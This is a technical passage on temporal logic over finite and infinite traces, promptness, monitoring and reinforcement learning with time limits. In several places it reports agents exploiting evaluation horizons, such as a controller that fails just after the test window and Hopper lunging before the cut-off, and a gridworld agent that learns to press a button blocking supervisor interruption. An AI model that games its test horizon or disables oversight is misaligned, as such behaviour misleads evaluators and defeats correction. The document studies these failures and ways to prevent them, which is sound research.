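The argument fails if the event itself depends on the future. Kupferman and colleagues give a system with three states. It starts in a state where *q* is true and can stay there for any number of steps, or forever. If it leaves, it spends one step in a state where *q* is false and then stays forever in a last state where *q* is true. Every run satisfies F G *q*, because from some step onwards *q* is always true. But for any *k*, a run can stay in the start state for more than *k* steps and then leave, which violates F[0,*k*] G *q*. Counting states doesn't give a bound because "*q* from now on" can be true or false in the start state, depending on whether the run will leave it.

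With probabilities, even a simple event may have no time bound. If the controller again skips each service with probability 1%, the pump fails by step 469 with probability 99%, but at every horizon there is still some probability that the controller has never skipped a service. Almost all runs eventually leave the loop at *s*, since servicing the pump forever has probability 0, but the loop still rules out a bound. *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* (Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadi and colleagues) treats separately whether all runs of a system satisfy an LTL formula and whether almost all do.

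The difference can be extreme for repeated events. If someone tosses a fair coin at every step, heads comes up infinitely often with probability 1. G[0,100] F[0,5] *heads* holds if the first 106 tosses contain no run of six tails, which has a probability of about 0.43. G F[0,5] *heads* has probability 0, because a run of six tails occurs sooner or later if the tosses never end. A longer deadline doesn't change this, since the same is true of a run of any given length.

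### An unknown but fixed bound

Kupferman and colleagues introduced PROMPT-LTL, which adds a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL, for designers who want a bound but do not know its size. A system satisfies a formula if there is a single number *k* such that every run satisfies the formula with "prompt eventually" read as F[0,*k*]. The three-state system fails the prompt version of F G *q* because its runs need arbitrarily large values of *k*.

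The definition only makes sense for a whole system. On a single trace, any event that occurs does so after some number of steps, so promptness adds nothing to a single "eventually".

A tool cannot check promptness by trying *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because it would never stop if no bound exists. Kupferman and colleagues color the steps of each run green or red, in alternating blocks. They require the color to change infinitely often and every prompt event to happen in the current block or the next one, or immediately afterwards. If no block is longer than *k* steps, no event takes more than 2*k* steps. The coloring condition is an ordinary LTL formula, which requires each block to end at some point but does not limit its length.

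This is enough for a controller with *n* internal states that outputs the colors itself. If one block lasted longer than *n* + 1 steps, the controller would be in the same internal state twice during that block. Repeating the same inputs could then keep it in this loop forever, and the color would never change again. The blocks therefore have at most *n* + 1 steps, and the waits are at most 2*n* + 2. Constructing a controller for a PROMPT-LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete and checking an existing system is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL.

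A controller may be able to satisfy an ordinary "eventually" but not the prompt version. In an example from Kupferman and colleagues, the environment decides when an input signal first switches off. The controller has to switch its output off at some point in response, and must eventually keep the output on forever. It can do this in every run, but the environment can keep the input on for longer than any proposed *k*.

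Finitary fairness, an older idea of Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger, applies unknown bounds to fairness conditions. Ordinary fairness conditions require that a waiting process get a turn infinitely often. Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) point out in *Promptness in ω-regular automata* that such conditions do not limit the time between successive visits to a state. A process could receive turns at steps 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, with the gaps growing forever. Finitary fairness rules this out by requiring a bound on the gaps in each run. The bound may differ between runs, whereas PROMPT-LTL requires one bound for all runs.

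Despite its name, finitary fairness is not a finitary property. No finite prefix determines whether it holds, because the gaps could stay short or start growing afterward. An unknown bound therefore doesn't help a learner. To make the rule learnable, the designer has to choose a number for each deadline and also limit the outer "always".

### Learning with a deadline

A policy for a temporal formula may need to take the history of the run into account, and a deadline makes the remaining time matter too. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must visit region A and then region B. Early in the episode the agent has time for a detour to collect rewards, but shortly before the deadline it has to move towards the region it still has to visit.

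The learner therefore adds the step number to the combined states of environment and automaton described earlier. The episode ends at the formula's horizon, by which point every run has either satisfied or violated the formula. For the response rule with a five-step deadline, the automaton needs only seven states: one for no waiting request, five for the age of the oldest waiting request (0 to 4 steps), and one for a violation. With a clock that runs from 0 to 105, each environment state has at most 742 combinations of automaton state and step number.

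Storing the recent history would also work, but it requires more states. With two propositions, each entry has four possible values, so six entries have 4,096 possible histories. A deadline of ten steps would require eleven entries, which have about 4.2 million possible histories, while the automaton would grow only from seven to twelve states. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh make the same objection to an earlier STL method, because its number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

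In *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023) used the automaton and clock to train a simulated delivery robot on a 6 × 6 grid. The robot had to visit a pickup point within 8 steps, a first delivery point within another 6, one of two further delivery points within 6 more, and then its base within 12. Including the steps between tasks, an episode lasted 35 steps. The robot also earned rewards for monitoring certain cells. Each move succeeded with probability 0.97 and otherwise left the robot where it was or took it to another neighbouring cell.

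The method aims to satisfy the deadlines with a required probability in every episode, including the first. This requires some prior knowledge, so Lin and colleagues gave the learner upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode to compute the worst-case probability of success that the robot can achieve from each combined state. It then removes every action that could lead to a state where this probability is below the requirement. If no actions remain, the robot takes the one with the highest worst-case probability of success. A more flexible version repeats the procedure for each of the four deadlines, which lets the robot collect rewards between tasks.

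Over 10,000 test episodes of the flexible version, the robot met the deadlines more often under stricter requirements but earned less reward. When the learner knew the error rate was 3% and the required probability was 0.5, the robot met the deadlines in 77.4% of episodes and earned an average reward of 79.0. With a required probability of 0.9, it met them in 97.8% of episodes and earned 49.8. When the learner also had to allow for errors of up to 13%, the robot met them in 99.89% of episodes and earned 20.7.

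These percentages are for a single episode. If the deliveries repeat without end, a guaranteed success probability of 0.9 per episode guarantees a probability of only about 0.35 for ten successes in a row, and the guaranteed probability tends to 0 as the number of episodes grows. Even with a success rate of 99.89%, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row would be about 0.33 if the episodes were independent.

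*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) shows how strongly a guarantee can depend on episode length. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without first entering a hazard. The researchers trained a cautious base policy with a limit of 100 steps, but by the end of training an episode took only about 14 steps on average, so they reduced the limit to 21. From about 10,000 runs, they concluded with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷ that the base policy violated the rule with probability at most 0.009.

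They then trained a faster policy that could not make any action more than α times as likely as the base policy did. Over an episode of *T* steps, the faster policy's violation probability is at most 0.009 · α*ᵀ*. With *T* = 21, this bound is about 0.1 at α = 1.12, but at α = 1.25 it is close to 1 and so useless. If the limit had stayed at 100 steps and the base policy's violation probability were still 0.009, keeping the bound at 0.1 would have required α to be about 1.024, so the faster policy could barely have differed from the base policy.

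The bound is also very conservative. In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the violation probability that the data supported stayed around 0.025 for α up to 1.25. But the gain in speed was small. At α = 1.12, successful episodes averaged 13.7 steps, down from 14.0.

Reducing the limit from 100 to 21 steps was safe because the task is an "until". A robot that reaches the goal within 21 steps without touching the hazard has also done so within 100 steps, or any longer limit. The bound on violations therefore also holds for the task without a deadline, although it doesn't cover anything the robot does after it reaches the goal. If the rule had been "never enter the hazard", the shorter limit would have weakened it, and the figure of 0.009 would not have covered anything after step 21.

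### Margins over a window

STL can also measure the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula, called robustness. For a condition such as "the temperature is below 90 degrees", robustness is the distance from the limit, positive if the condition holds and negative if it does not. In the standard definition, the robustness of G[*a*,*b*] φ is the minimum robustness of φ over the window, and the robustness of F[*a*,*b*] φ is the maximum.

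Lengthening the window of an "always" can therefore only lower its robustness or leave it unchanged. Suppose that the pump's oil level is 11 cm in *s* and falls by 1 cm per step in the chain, and that the pump is safe as long as the level is above 0.5 cm. If the controller skips the first service, the robustness of "always safe" is 5.5 over the first 5 steps, 0.5 over the first 10, and −0.5 over the first 11. The robustness over 5 steps is an upper limit on the robustness over any longer window, so a large margin does not show that the pump will stay safe. But a margin can give an early warning if the measured quantity reflects the approaching failure. Here, the oil level falls from the first step after the skip, while the label *safe* stays the same until the pump fails.

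Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used robustness over short windows as a reward. In one experiment, a learner balanced a pole on a cart in episodes of at most 500 steps. The usual reward was 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. A learner could do well on this reward while the cart drifted slowly to one side, because the episode ended before the cart reached the edge. The researchers replaced this reward with one based on an STL formula, which required the pole to always stay within 2 degrees of upright, the cart to always stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed to fall repeatedly below 0.01.

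The formula has no time limit, so they evaluated it on 15-step segments. Instead of taking the minimum, they multiplied values between 0 and 1, and the product also cannot rise as the window grows. From early in training, the learner with the STL reward balanced the pole for longer, averaged over several random seeds, than the one with the usual reward. The comparison still ended after 500 steps. The reward for a state depends only on the steps that remain in its segment, so a drift that causes trouble 20 steps later affects the reward only if the cart's position or speed already shows the problem.

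## Judging runs that end: temporal logic on finite traces

Some runs end by themselves, as when a robot delivers its parcel, an office closes a case, or a training episode reaches its last step. For such runs, a designer can use LTL's operators without adding time limits and evaluate them on the finite trace. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi presented this logic, LTLf, in 2013. It has the same syntax as LTL, but a formula can mean something quite different when the trace has a last step.

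### What changes at the last step

Let *u* be a finite trace with entries *u*[0] to *u*[*n*]. F, G and U work as in LTL, except that only the steps up to *n* count.

The "next" operator has nothing to refer to at step *n*, so LTLf has two versions of it:

- X φ ("strong next") is true at step *k* when *k* < *n* and φ holds at step *k* + 1.
- N φ ("weak next") is true at step *k* when *k* = *n* or φ holds at step *k* + 1.

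At the last step, X φ is false and N φ is true, whatever φ is. N *false* is true only at the last step, so it is abbreviated *last*.

Suppose a valve must close one step after it opens. If it opens at the last step of a trace, G(*open* → X *closed*) is false and G(*open* → N *closed*) is true. Choosing the wrong next operator can make a formula useless. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) points out that no finite trace satisfies G X φ, because the last step has no successor, and that every finite trace satisfies F N φ, because N φ holds at the last step. For example, G X *true*, which means "there is always a next step", holds on every infinite trace but on no finite one.

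Formulas about repeated events also lose their usual meaning on finite traces, where G F *a* just means "*a* holds at the last step". If G F *a* is true, then F *a* is true at the last step, which is possible only if *a* holds there. Conversely, if *a* holds at the last step, then F *a* is true at every step. F G *a* also means just that *a* holds at the last step. In LTLf, a pendulum that happens to swing through the upright position at the last step therefore satisfies both F G *up* and G F *up*, which have different meanings on infinite traces.

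Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, show the same effect with a rule for peer review. The rule requires every reviewer to reach a moment after which each of their submissions eventually receives an evaluation. On a finite trace, this becomes a deadline, requiring all of the reviewer's submissions to have their evaluations at the last step.

### From a formula to an automaton

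A program can evaluate an LTLf formula step by step by separating what it requires now from what it requires later:

- G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ N G φ
- F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

The program reads one entry, replaces the propositions with their truth values, simplifies, and carries the formulas under N and X over to the next step. If the trace ends, formulas under N count as true and those under X count as false. Only finitely many logically distinct formulas can remain after a step, and each becomes a state of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine that changes state as it reads the trace and accepts or rejects the trace based on the state it ends in.

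If *safe* is true at the current entry, G *safe* reduces to N G *safe*, which is true if the trace ends there and otherwise requires G *safe* at the next step. If *safe* is false, the formula reduces permanently to *false*. The DFA therefore has two states: an accepting state, "safe so far", and a rejecting state, "failed", which it can never leave.

If the controller skips the pump's first service, this automaton stays in "safe so far" through step 10 and moves to "failed" at step 11. The run's trace therefore satisfies G *safe* if it ends at step 10 but violates it if it ends at step 11.

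The automaton for F *goal* rejects until the goal occurs and accepts from then on. The automaton for the response rule G(*request* → F *grant*) also needs only two states, "no open request" (accepting) and "open request" (rejecting), but it can move back and forth between them. A trace that ends with an open request violates the rule, even if the grant would have come one step later.

These examples are unusually small. According to Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, the DFA for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But some algorithms for building and shrinking DFAs work well in practice. Automata for infinite traces are much harder to make deterministic, which has long held back synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formula. The advantage of finite traces is mostly practical, because LTL and LTLf have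 the same worst-case complexity both for synthesis and for deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula, according to a table in Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*.

### Finite does not mean bounded

An LTLf trace can have any finite length. The formula "*a* holds at the last step" depends on entry 10 of a trace that ends at step 10 and on entry 1,000,000 of one that ends at step 1,000,000, so no single horizon decides it for all traces. An LTLf objective becomes finitary only if something outside the formula limits the length of the run. For example, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses LTLf for training episodes that all end at a fixed step *H*, so every formula is a condition on the first *H* + 1 entries.

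The fact that runs end does not help a learner if their length has no limit. In the look-alike environments used to prove the PAC theorem, one could end each run as soon as it leaves the first state. Every run would then be finite with probability 1, but the learner would still need more and more samples as exits became rarer.

The distinction also affects computational complexity. Artale and colleagues studied logics that combine temporal operators with statements about individuals, such as the rule about reviewers. For several of these logics, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is EXPSPACE-complete on both infinite and finite traces. The complexity falls to NEXPTIME only when the traces have a given maximum length.

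To apply an LTLf formula φ to an infinite run, we must specify which of the run's prefixes should satisfy it. This choice determines the class of the resulting property. In the last column, φ is the formula "*a* holds at the last step".

| Condition on the endless run | Class | Meaning for "*a* holds at the last step" |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix that ends at a fixed step *H* satisfies φ | Finitary | *a* holds at step *H* |
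| Some prefix satisfies φ | Guarantee | F *a* |
| Every prefix satisfies φ | Safety | G *a* |
| Infinitely many prefixes satisfy φ | Recurrence | G F *a* |
| All but finitely many prefixes satisfy φ | Persistence | F G *a* |

The names of the last two classes come from Manna and Pnueli. Aminof and colleagues built a logic for infinite traces, LTLf+, from the four conditions that have no fixed step. They write ∃φ for "some prefix", ∀φ for "every prefix", ∀∃φ for "infinitely many prefixes" and ∃∀φ for "all but finitely many prefixes". An LTLf+ formula combines such statements with "and", "or" and "not". "Always safe" is ∀(G *safe*). The two pendulum formulas, which are equivalent in LTLf, have different meanings in LTLf+.

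### Finite automata for endless runs

LTLf+ can express exactly the same properties as LTL, and tools can process it largely with DFAs. For ∀φ, Bansal and colleagues build a DFA for "not φ" and remove every transition out of its accepting states. A run that enters one of these states has a prefix that violates φ, so the run satisfies ∀φ if it never enters one.

For ∀(G *safe*), this again gives the two states "safe so far" and "failed", and a run satisfies the formula if it stays in the first forever. A tool given the pump's transitions can combine them with this automaton to find every state from which the controller can avoid "failed" forever. The only such state is *s*. The computation uses no horizon, so it identifies all ten chain states as doomed and would do the same for a chain of any length.

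Requiring every prefix to satisfy a formula can have surprising results when the formula contains "or", because different prefixes can satisfy different parts. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, *a* holds only at step 0 and *b* only at step 1. The first prefix satisfies G *a* ∨ F *b* because *a* has held throughout, and all longer prefixes satisfy it because *b* has occurred. If *b* first occurred at step 2, the prefix ending at step 1 would satisfy neither part.

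Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+ but did not show how to compute it. Weinhuber and colleagues published the first translation in 2026. It first rewrites the LTL formula so that operators of the "always" and "eventually" kinds alternate at most once, which can make the formula exponentially longer. The remaining steps increase the length of each part only linearly. They make every "next" strong in a guarantee formula, which some prefix must then satisfy, and weak in a safety formula, which every prefix must then satisfy.

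"Infinitely often" is harder to translate. For example, on a trace with *a* at step 0, *b* at step 1, *c* at step 2 and nothing afterwards, the formula σ = *a* ∧ X(*b* U *c*) is true only at step 0, but infinitely many prefixes satisfy it, because every prefix that ends at step 2 or later does. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count, for each starting step, only the first prefix that completes σ. Each starting step then contributes at most one prefix, and infinitely many prefixes count exactly when σ holds at infinitely many steps.

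Although the formula is longer, the final automaton's size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the original formula, the same worst case as existing translations. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation with the Spot library but leave its practical use to future work.

Synthesis has the same worst-case complexity for LTLf+ as for LTL, but checking an existing system is EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+ and PSPACE-complete for LTL. Aminof and colleagues avoid this increase with a second logic, PPLTL+, whose finite-trace formulas are evaluated at the last step and refer to earlier steps with operators such as "once" and "since". Its automata are at most singly exponential in size, checking is PSPACE-complete, and synthesis has lower worst-case complexity than for LTL. However, translating an LTLf formula into one that refers to the past can make it exponentially longer.

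These translations do not change which runs satisfy the property. "Always safe" still has no horizon when written as ∀(G *safe*), so it remains impossible to PAC-learn.

### Controllers that keep running

LTLf synthesis needs a rule for applying a finite-trace formula to a controller that does not stop. Bansal and colleagues report that most tools use the "some prefix" condition, under which a run satisfies the formula if at least one of its finite prefixes does.

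This works for tasks with a goal, but it makes "always safe" trivial to satisfy. If the pump starts in working order, the prefix containing only step 0 satisfies G *safe*, so every controller meets the specification, including one that skips the first service. Some tools let the controller end the run instead, but the controller can then meet the specification by stopping at step 0.

Under the "some prefix" condition, G *safe* ∧ F *goal* requires the system to stay safe only until it reaches the goal. A designer who wants safety to continue after that can write ∀(G *safe*) ∧ ∃(F *goal*) in LTLf+.

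Bansal and colleagues also found that controllers that never stop are harder to check than controllers that terminate (EXPSPACE-complete rather than PSPACE-complete). A run that ends is a counterexample if its whole trace violates φ, while a run that never ends is a counterexample only if every one of its prefixes violates φ. An automaton that recognizes runs of the second kind can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

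For example, suppose an endless log of *n*-bit codes contains a divider, and every code after the divider must also occur before it. An LTLf formula that must hold on every prefix can express this. If a prefix ends with a code after the divider, the formula requires that code to occur before the divider. Because LTLf can refer to the end of the prefix, the formula deals with only one code at a time, and its length grows only with *n*². But an automaton that reads the log has to keep track of which codes occurred before the divider. For *n* = 5, there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion possible sets of them.

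Because of this difference, Bansal and colleagues recommend that synthesis tools produce controllers that terminate. This makes sense when the task ends, but such a controller does not work for a pump that has to keep running.

### Extending a trace beyond its end

Adding infinitely many steps to the end of a finite trace also lets one use tools designed for LTL. In 2014, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali studied when this leaves the meaning of a formula unchanged. In their construction, a new proposition *end* is true at every added step and all other propositions are false. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if each finite trace satisfies it in LTLf exactly when the extended trace satisfies it in LTL. Artale and colleagues study the same notion for first-order temporal logic.

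"Eventually *goal*" is insensitive because *goal* is false at all the added steps, so they cannot make the formula true. The response rule G(*request* → F *grant*) is also insensitive, because the added steps contain neither requests nor grants. G F *a* is sensitive because in LTLf it is true if *a* holds at the last step, but it is false on every extended trace, since *a* is false at all the added steps.

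For safety rules, the result can depend on how the designer names the propositions. Let *failed* be true exactly when the pump is in state *f*. While the pump is running, G *safe* and G ¬*failed* mean the same thing. But G ¬*failed* is insensitive to infiniteness and G *safe* is not, because both propositions are false in the added steps. Suppose the controller skips the first service and the trace ends at step 5, with the pump in *d*5. The extended trace violates G *safe* at step 6 and never violates G ¬*failed*, although the real pump fails at step 11.

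Repeating the last entry forever, as Manna and Pnueli do for programs that stop, avoids the problem with names. It also preserves the truth value of every LTLf formula without a "next" operator. The steps from the last original one onwards are identical, so a formula that holds at one of them holds at all of them. For example, G F *a* still means that *a* holds at the last step of the finite trace. For the pump, however, this method repeats *safe* forever and again leaves out the failure at step 11.

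Both methods assume that nothing relevant happens after the trace ends. This is reasonable for a program that has terminated or a drone that has landed, but not for a pump that someone has merely stopped observing.

### Satisfied, violated or inconclusive

A runtime monitor needs to distinguish "no violation so far" from "no violation possible". LTLf does not make this distinction, since it evaluates each prefix as if the run had ended there. Three-valued monitoring (LTL3) keeps the formula's infinite-trace meaning. Its verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula (a good prefix), "violated" if none does (a bad prefix), and "inconclusive" otherwise.

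| Formula | Trace so far | LTLf verdict | Three-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *safe* | Safe at every step | Satisfied | Inconclusive |
| G *safe* | Unsafe at some step | Violated | Violated |
| F *goal* | No goal yet | Violated | Inconclusive |
| F *goal* | Goal reached | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| G F *a* | *a* holds at the latest step | Satisfied | Inconclusive |
| G[0,100] *safe* | Safe at steps 0 to 100 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

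The two-state automaton for "always safe" gives both the LTLf verdict and the three-valued monitor's verdict. The LTLf verdict depends only on whether the current state accepts. The three-valued verdict also depends on which states are still reachable, and since "failed" is reachable from "safe so far", the monitor never outputs "satisfied" for this rule. For G F *a*, the monitor always outputs "inconclusive", because no finite trace determines whether *a* occurs infinitely often.

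A test report that lists "always safe" as satisfied after 10,000 steps has thus replaced the original rule with "safe up to step 9,999". The verdict "inconclusive" avoids this mistake, but it does not show when a failure is already certain. A pump in *s* and a pump in *d*10 both get this verdict, because neither has produced a bad prefix.

### Rewards from finite-trace formulas

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt, an early use of LTLf in reinforcement learning. A bolt is a monitor that runs alongside the learner, tracks a formula, and adds information about the formula's progress to the state the policy acts on. Other methods compute a reward from the automaton. The simplest gives a reward at the end of the episode only if the trace satisfies the formula.

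Such a reward can be too rare to learn from. Bacchiani compared it with a shaped reward, which also pays the learner at each step for any increase in a potential Φ that measures how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over an episode of *H* steps, these payments add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀.

The intermediate values cancel. The final potential takes one value if the run satisfies the formula and a lower one if it does not, and the policy cannot influence the initial potential. The expected total reward is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the satisfaction probability. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, but the shaped reward gives the learner feedback throughout the episode.

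In one of Bacchiani's tests, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit several colours without hitting a wall, and move away from bombs after staying in contact with them for too long. With the shaped reward, all 28 training runs produced a policy that satisfied the formula. With the end-of-episode reward, none of 28 did, even in checks with up to 2 million episodes. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, all 11 runs succeeded with the shaped reward and none of 11 with the end-of-episode reward. With a fixed episode length, these objectives are finitary and therefore PAC-learnable, but the experiment used ordinary Q-learning, which does not explore as carefully as a PAC algorithm.

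A formula can also correct a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. In a small environment from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, an agent can press a button that prevents a supervisor from interrupting it. With only the environment's own reward, the agent learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs. With either reward based on the formula F *goal* ∧ G ¬*button_pressed*, it avoided the button in all 50. It then satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible in this environment.

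### Rules that a run never tests

A finite trace can satisfy a rule vacuously, meaning that the situation the rule covers never arises. For example, G(*request* → F *grant*) is true of every trace without a request. Bacchiani's main concern is how often trained policies satisfy formulas this way.

His standard example is FrozenLake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. He added an optional square labelled *act* and the rule that every *act* must eventually lead to a *reset*:

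F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G(*act* → F *reset*).

Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One passes through *act* and later *reset*, while the other avoids *act*. To check whether the reset rule mattered on a successful run, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with *false* and evaluates the formula again. If the run still satisfies the new formula, the rule was vacuous on that run. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs on which the rule was vacuous.

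He trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for other policies that were about equally successful. With the end-of-episode reward, the score was 0.24 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.33). With the shaped reward, it was 0.17 lower. The environment's own reward made no clear difference. These results come from a single small grid and may not generalize, but they show that policies with the same success rate can differ in whether they ever reach a situation where the rule applies.

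In a version of the Taxi environment with 22-step episodes, every learned policy avoided the maintenance warning. The rule that a taxi with a warning must return to the maintenance location therefore held in every successful episode, but none of these episodes tested it.

This matters when the system keeps running after the training horizon. Suppose the pump had a warning light and the rule "every warning eventually leads to a repair". If training episodes end before the first warning, they all satisfy the rule, so a controller that ignores the light could go unnoticed until the first warning in actual use.

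Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule and training again can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1 and is optimal for both, so any difference between the trained policies may be accidental. He also examined 173 published specifications containing 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that one could weaken in this way. Only 631 of these occurrences passed a basic check for whether weakening them would produce a meaningful comparison.

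### Counting violations in robot runs

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, deal with untested rules by counting how often each rule applies. Their benchmark uses ten LTLf templates to check how robots handle objects. One template requires a stable grasp from the moment a robot picks something up until it lets go:

G(*grasped* → (*stable* U *released*)).

The rule's automaton has three states: no open obligation, grasp in progress, and violation. If a run ends while the robot is still holding an object steadily, the rule is violated under LTLf, because "until" requires that the release happen.

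The automaton cannot leave the violation state, so it can detect only one violation per run. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second formula that describes recovery, and restart the monitor once the robot has recovered. They then divide the number of violations by the number of triggered events, which are occasions when a rule started to apply and the robot then fulfilled or violated it. This prevents a robot from getting a better score merely because it rarely picks anything up.

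The experiments covered seven robot control models on 50 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO. Not every model ran on both, and each model had 50 runs per task. On LIBERO, models that completed more tasks had fewer violations per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, models that completed more tasks tended to have more violations per event, but with only five models the correlation of +0.66 was not statistically significant. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones, but successful runs also contained violations. In plating and serving tasks, the rate was higher among successful runs (about 0.10 per event) than among all runs (about 0.06).

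On RoboCasa365, the rate rose from about 0.03 violations per event in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. The longer tasks also involve different actions, so length alone may not explain the increase. But applying the rate from the shortest tasks to the longest would have underestimated their rate by more than half.

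## How policies trained to a fixed or random horizon behave

Suppose the pump's controller must satisfy "safe up to step 100" with probability 1 and, subject to that, collect as much reward as possible by step 100. A skip at step *t* causes failure at step *t* + 11, so the controller can skip only from step 90 onwards. Skipping at step 90 keeps the pump in the chain from step 91 to step 100 and earns all ten rewards, while skipping later earns fewer by step 100. The optimal policy therefore services the pump at steps 0 to 89 and skips at step 90, and the pump fails at step 101. This policy satisfies the bounded rule but violates "always safe", both with probability 1.

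A longer horizon only postpones the failure. With *H* = 1,000 the best time to skip is step 990, and with *H* = 1,000,000 it is step 999,990. The bounded rule treats all policies that service the pump up to step *H* − 11 as equally good, and the reward then favours the one that fails right after the horizon. The controller that skips at random with probability 1% is easier to catch, because it satisfies the 100-step rule with probability of only about 0.40. A test up to step 100 is much weaker evidence about a policy optimised for the same 100 steps.

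### Why the exploit needs a clock

Before the first skip, the pump is in the same state *s* at every step. A policy that sees only the current state cannot wait for step 90, so it skips with the same probability *q* at each step. It satisfies the 100-step rule with probability (1 − *q*)⁹⁰, which equals 1 only if *q* = 0. Without a clock, the only policy that is certain to satisfy the bounded rule never skips, so it also satisfies "always safe".

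This protection disappears if the rule only has to hold with probability 0.99. Then *q* can be about 0.00011, and the pump eventually fails with probability 1. A policy with memory can also count steps, and one without memory may be able to infer the time from its observations, for example from a meter that records past services. The methods described earlier for learning bounded rules deliberately supply a clock.

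*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same exploit in a task with two states. An agent in state A can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. If an episode lasts *T* steps, the best plan is to stay in A for *T* − 1 steps and then jump. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn this plan, while one that doesn't know it does best to stay in A throughout (at least when *T* is 3 or more and rewards are not discounted).

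Pardo and colleagues also gave PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the remaining time as an extra input. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit. The jump gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. PPO without the extra input did not learn to do this.

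If the deadline is real, such behaviour is correct. In another of their tasks, a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead in a slow queue. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of causing a collision. The agent with a clock learned to adjust how often it overtook based on the time and distance left. In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) also include time in the state for tasks with deadlines. They warn against rewarding speed as a substitute for punctuality, because an agent can exploit the speed reward and still miss the deadline.

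### Cut-offs that are not part of the task

Often the time limit exists only to make training practical. Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. After a step with reward *r* that leads to state *s*′, they move the estimate for the previous state towards

*r* + γ*v*(*s*′),

where *v*(*s*′) is the current estimate for *s*′ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. If the task really ends at *s*′, the target is just *r*. If the episode stops only because time has run out, Pardo and colleagues keep the term γ*v*(*s*′), since more rewards would have followed.

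One experiment compared two ways of treating a time limit, using a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and each episode lasted three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real end, but had no clock, headed for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time. The same kind of agent with a clock stayed where it was when it could not reach the goal in time. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off headed for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy without a time limit.

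On Hopper, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the cut-off, then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. That run was 5,000 times as long as a training episode. It was still finite, but it shows that short episodes need not produce short-sighted behaviour.

Bootstrapping makes the learner count rewards past the cut-off, but it doesn't extend the safety rule to those later steps. In the pump example, bootstrapping alone makes no difference, because the failure state has a reward of 0 and skipping still earns more than servicing. If every step after failure cost 1 and γ were 0.99, skipping would be worth about −80, so a learner with correct value estimates would keep servicing the pump. A learner that has a clock and treats step 100 as a real end would still skip at step 90.

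The estimates also have to be learned from experience. If the chain had 1,000 states and every training episode started in *s* and lasted 100 steps, no episode would reach the failure. The learner would bootstrap from states without having seen what follows them. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes in varied states, which would help here if some episodes began late in the chain.

Later software has made the distinction standard. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a library of training environments, uses separate signals for "termination", when the state ends the episode, and "truncation", when a time limit does. Its example is a racing car that is about to crash just beyond the finish line. If the episode terminates at the line, the crash does not matter, but if it is truncated there, the agent has a reason to drive as if the race continued. *A Survey of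 Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

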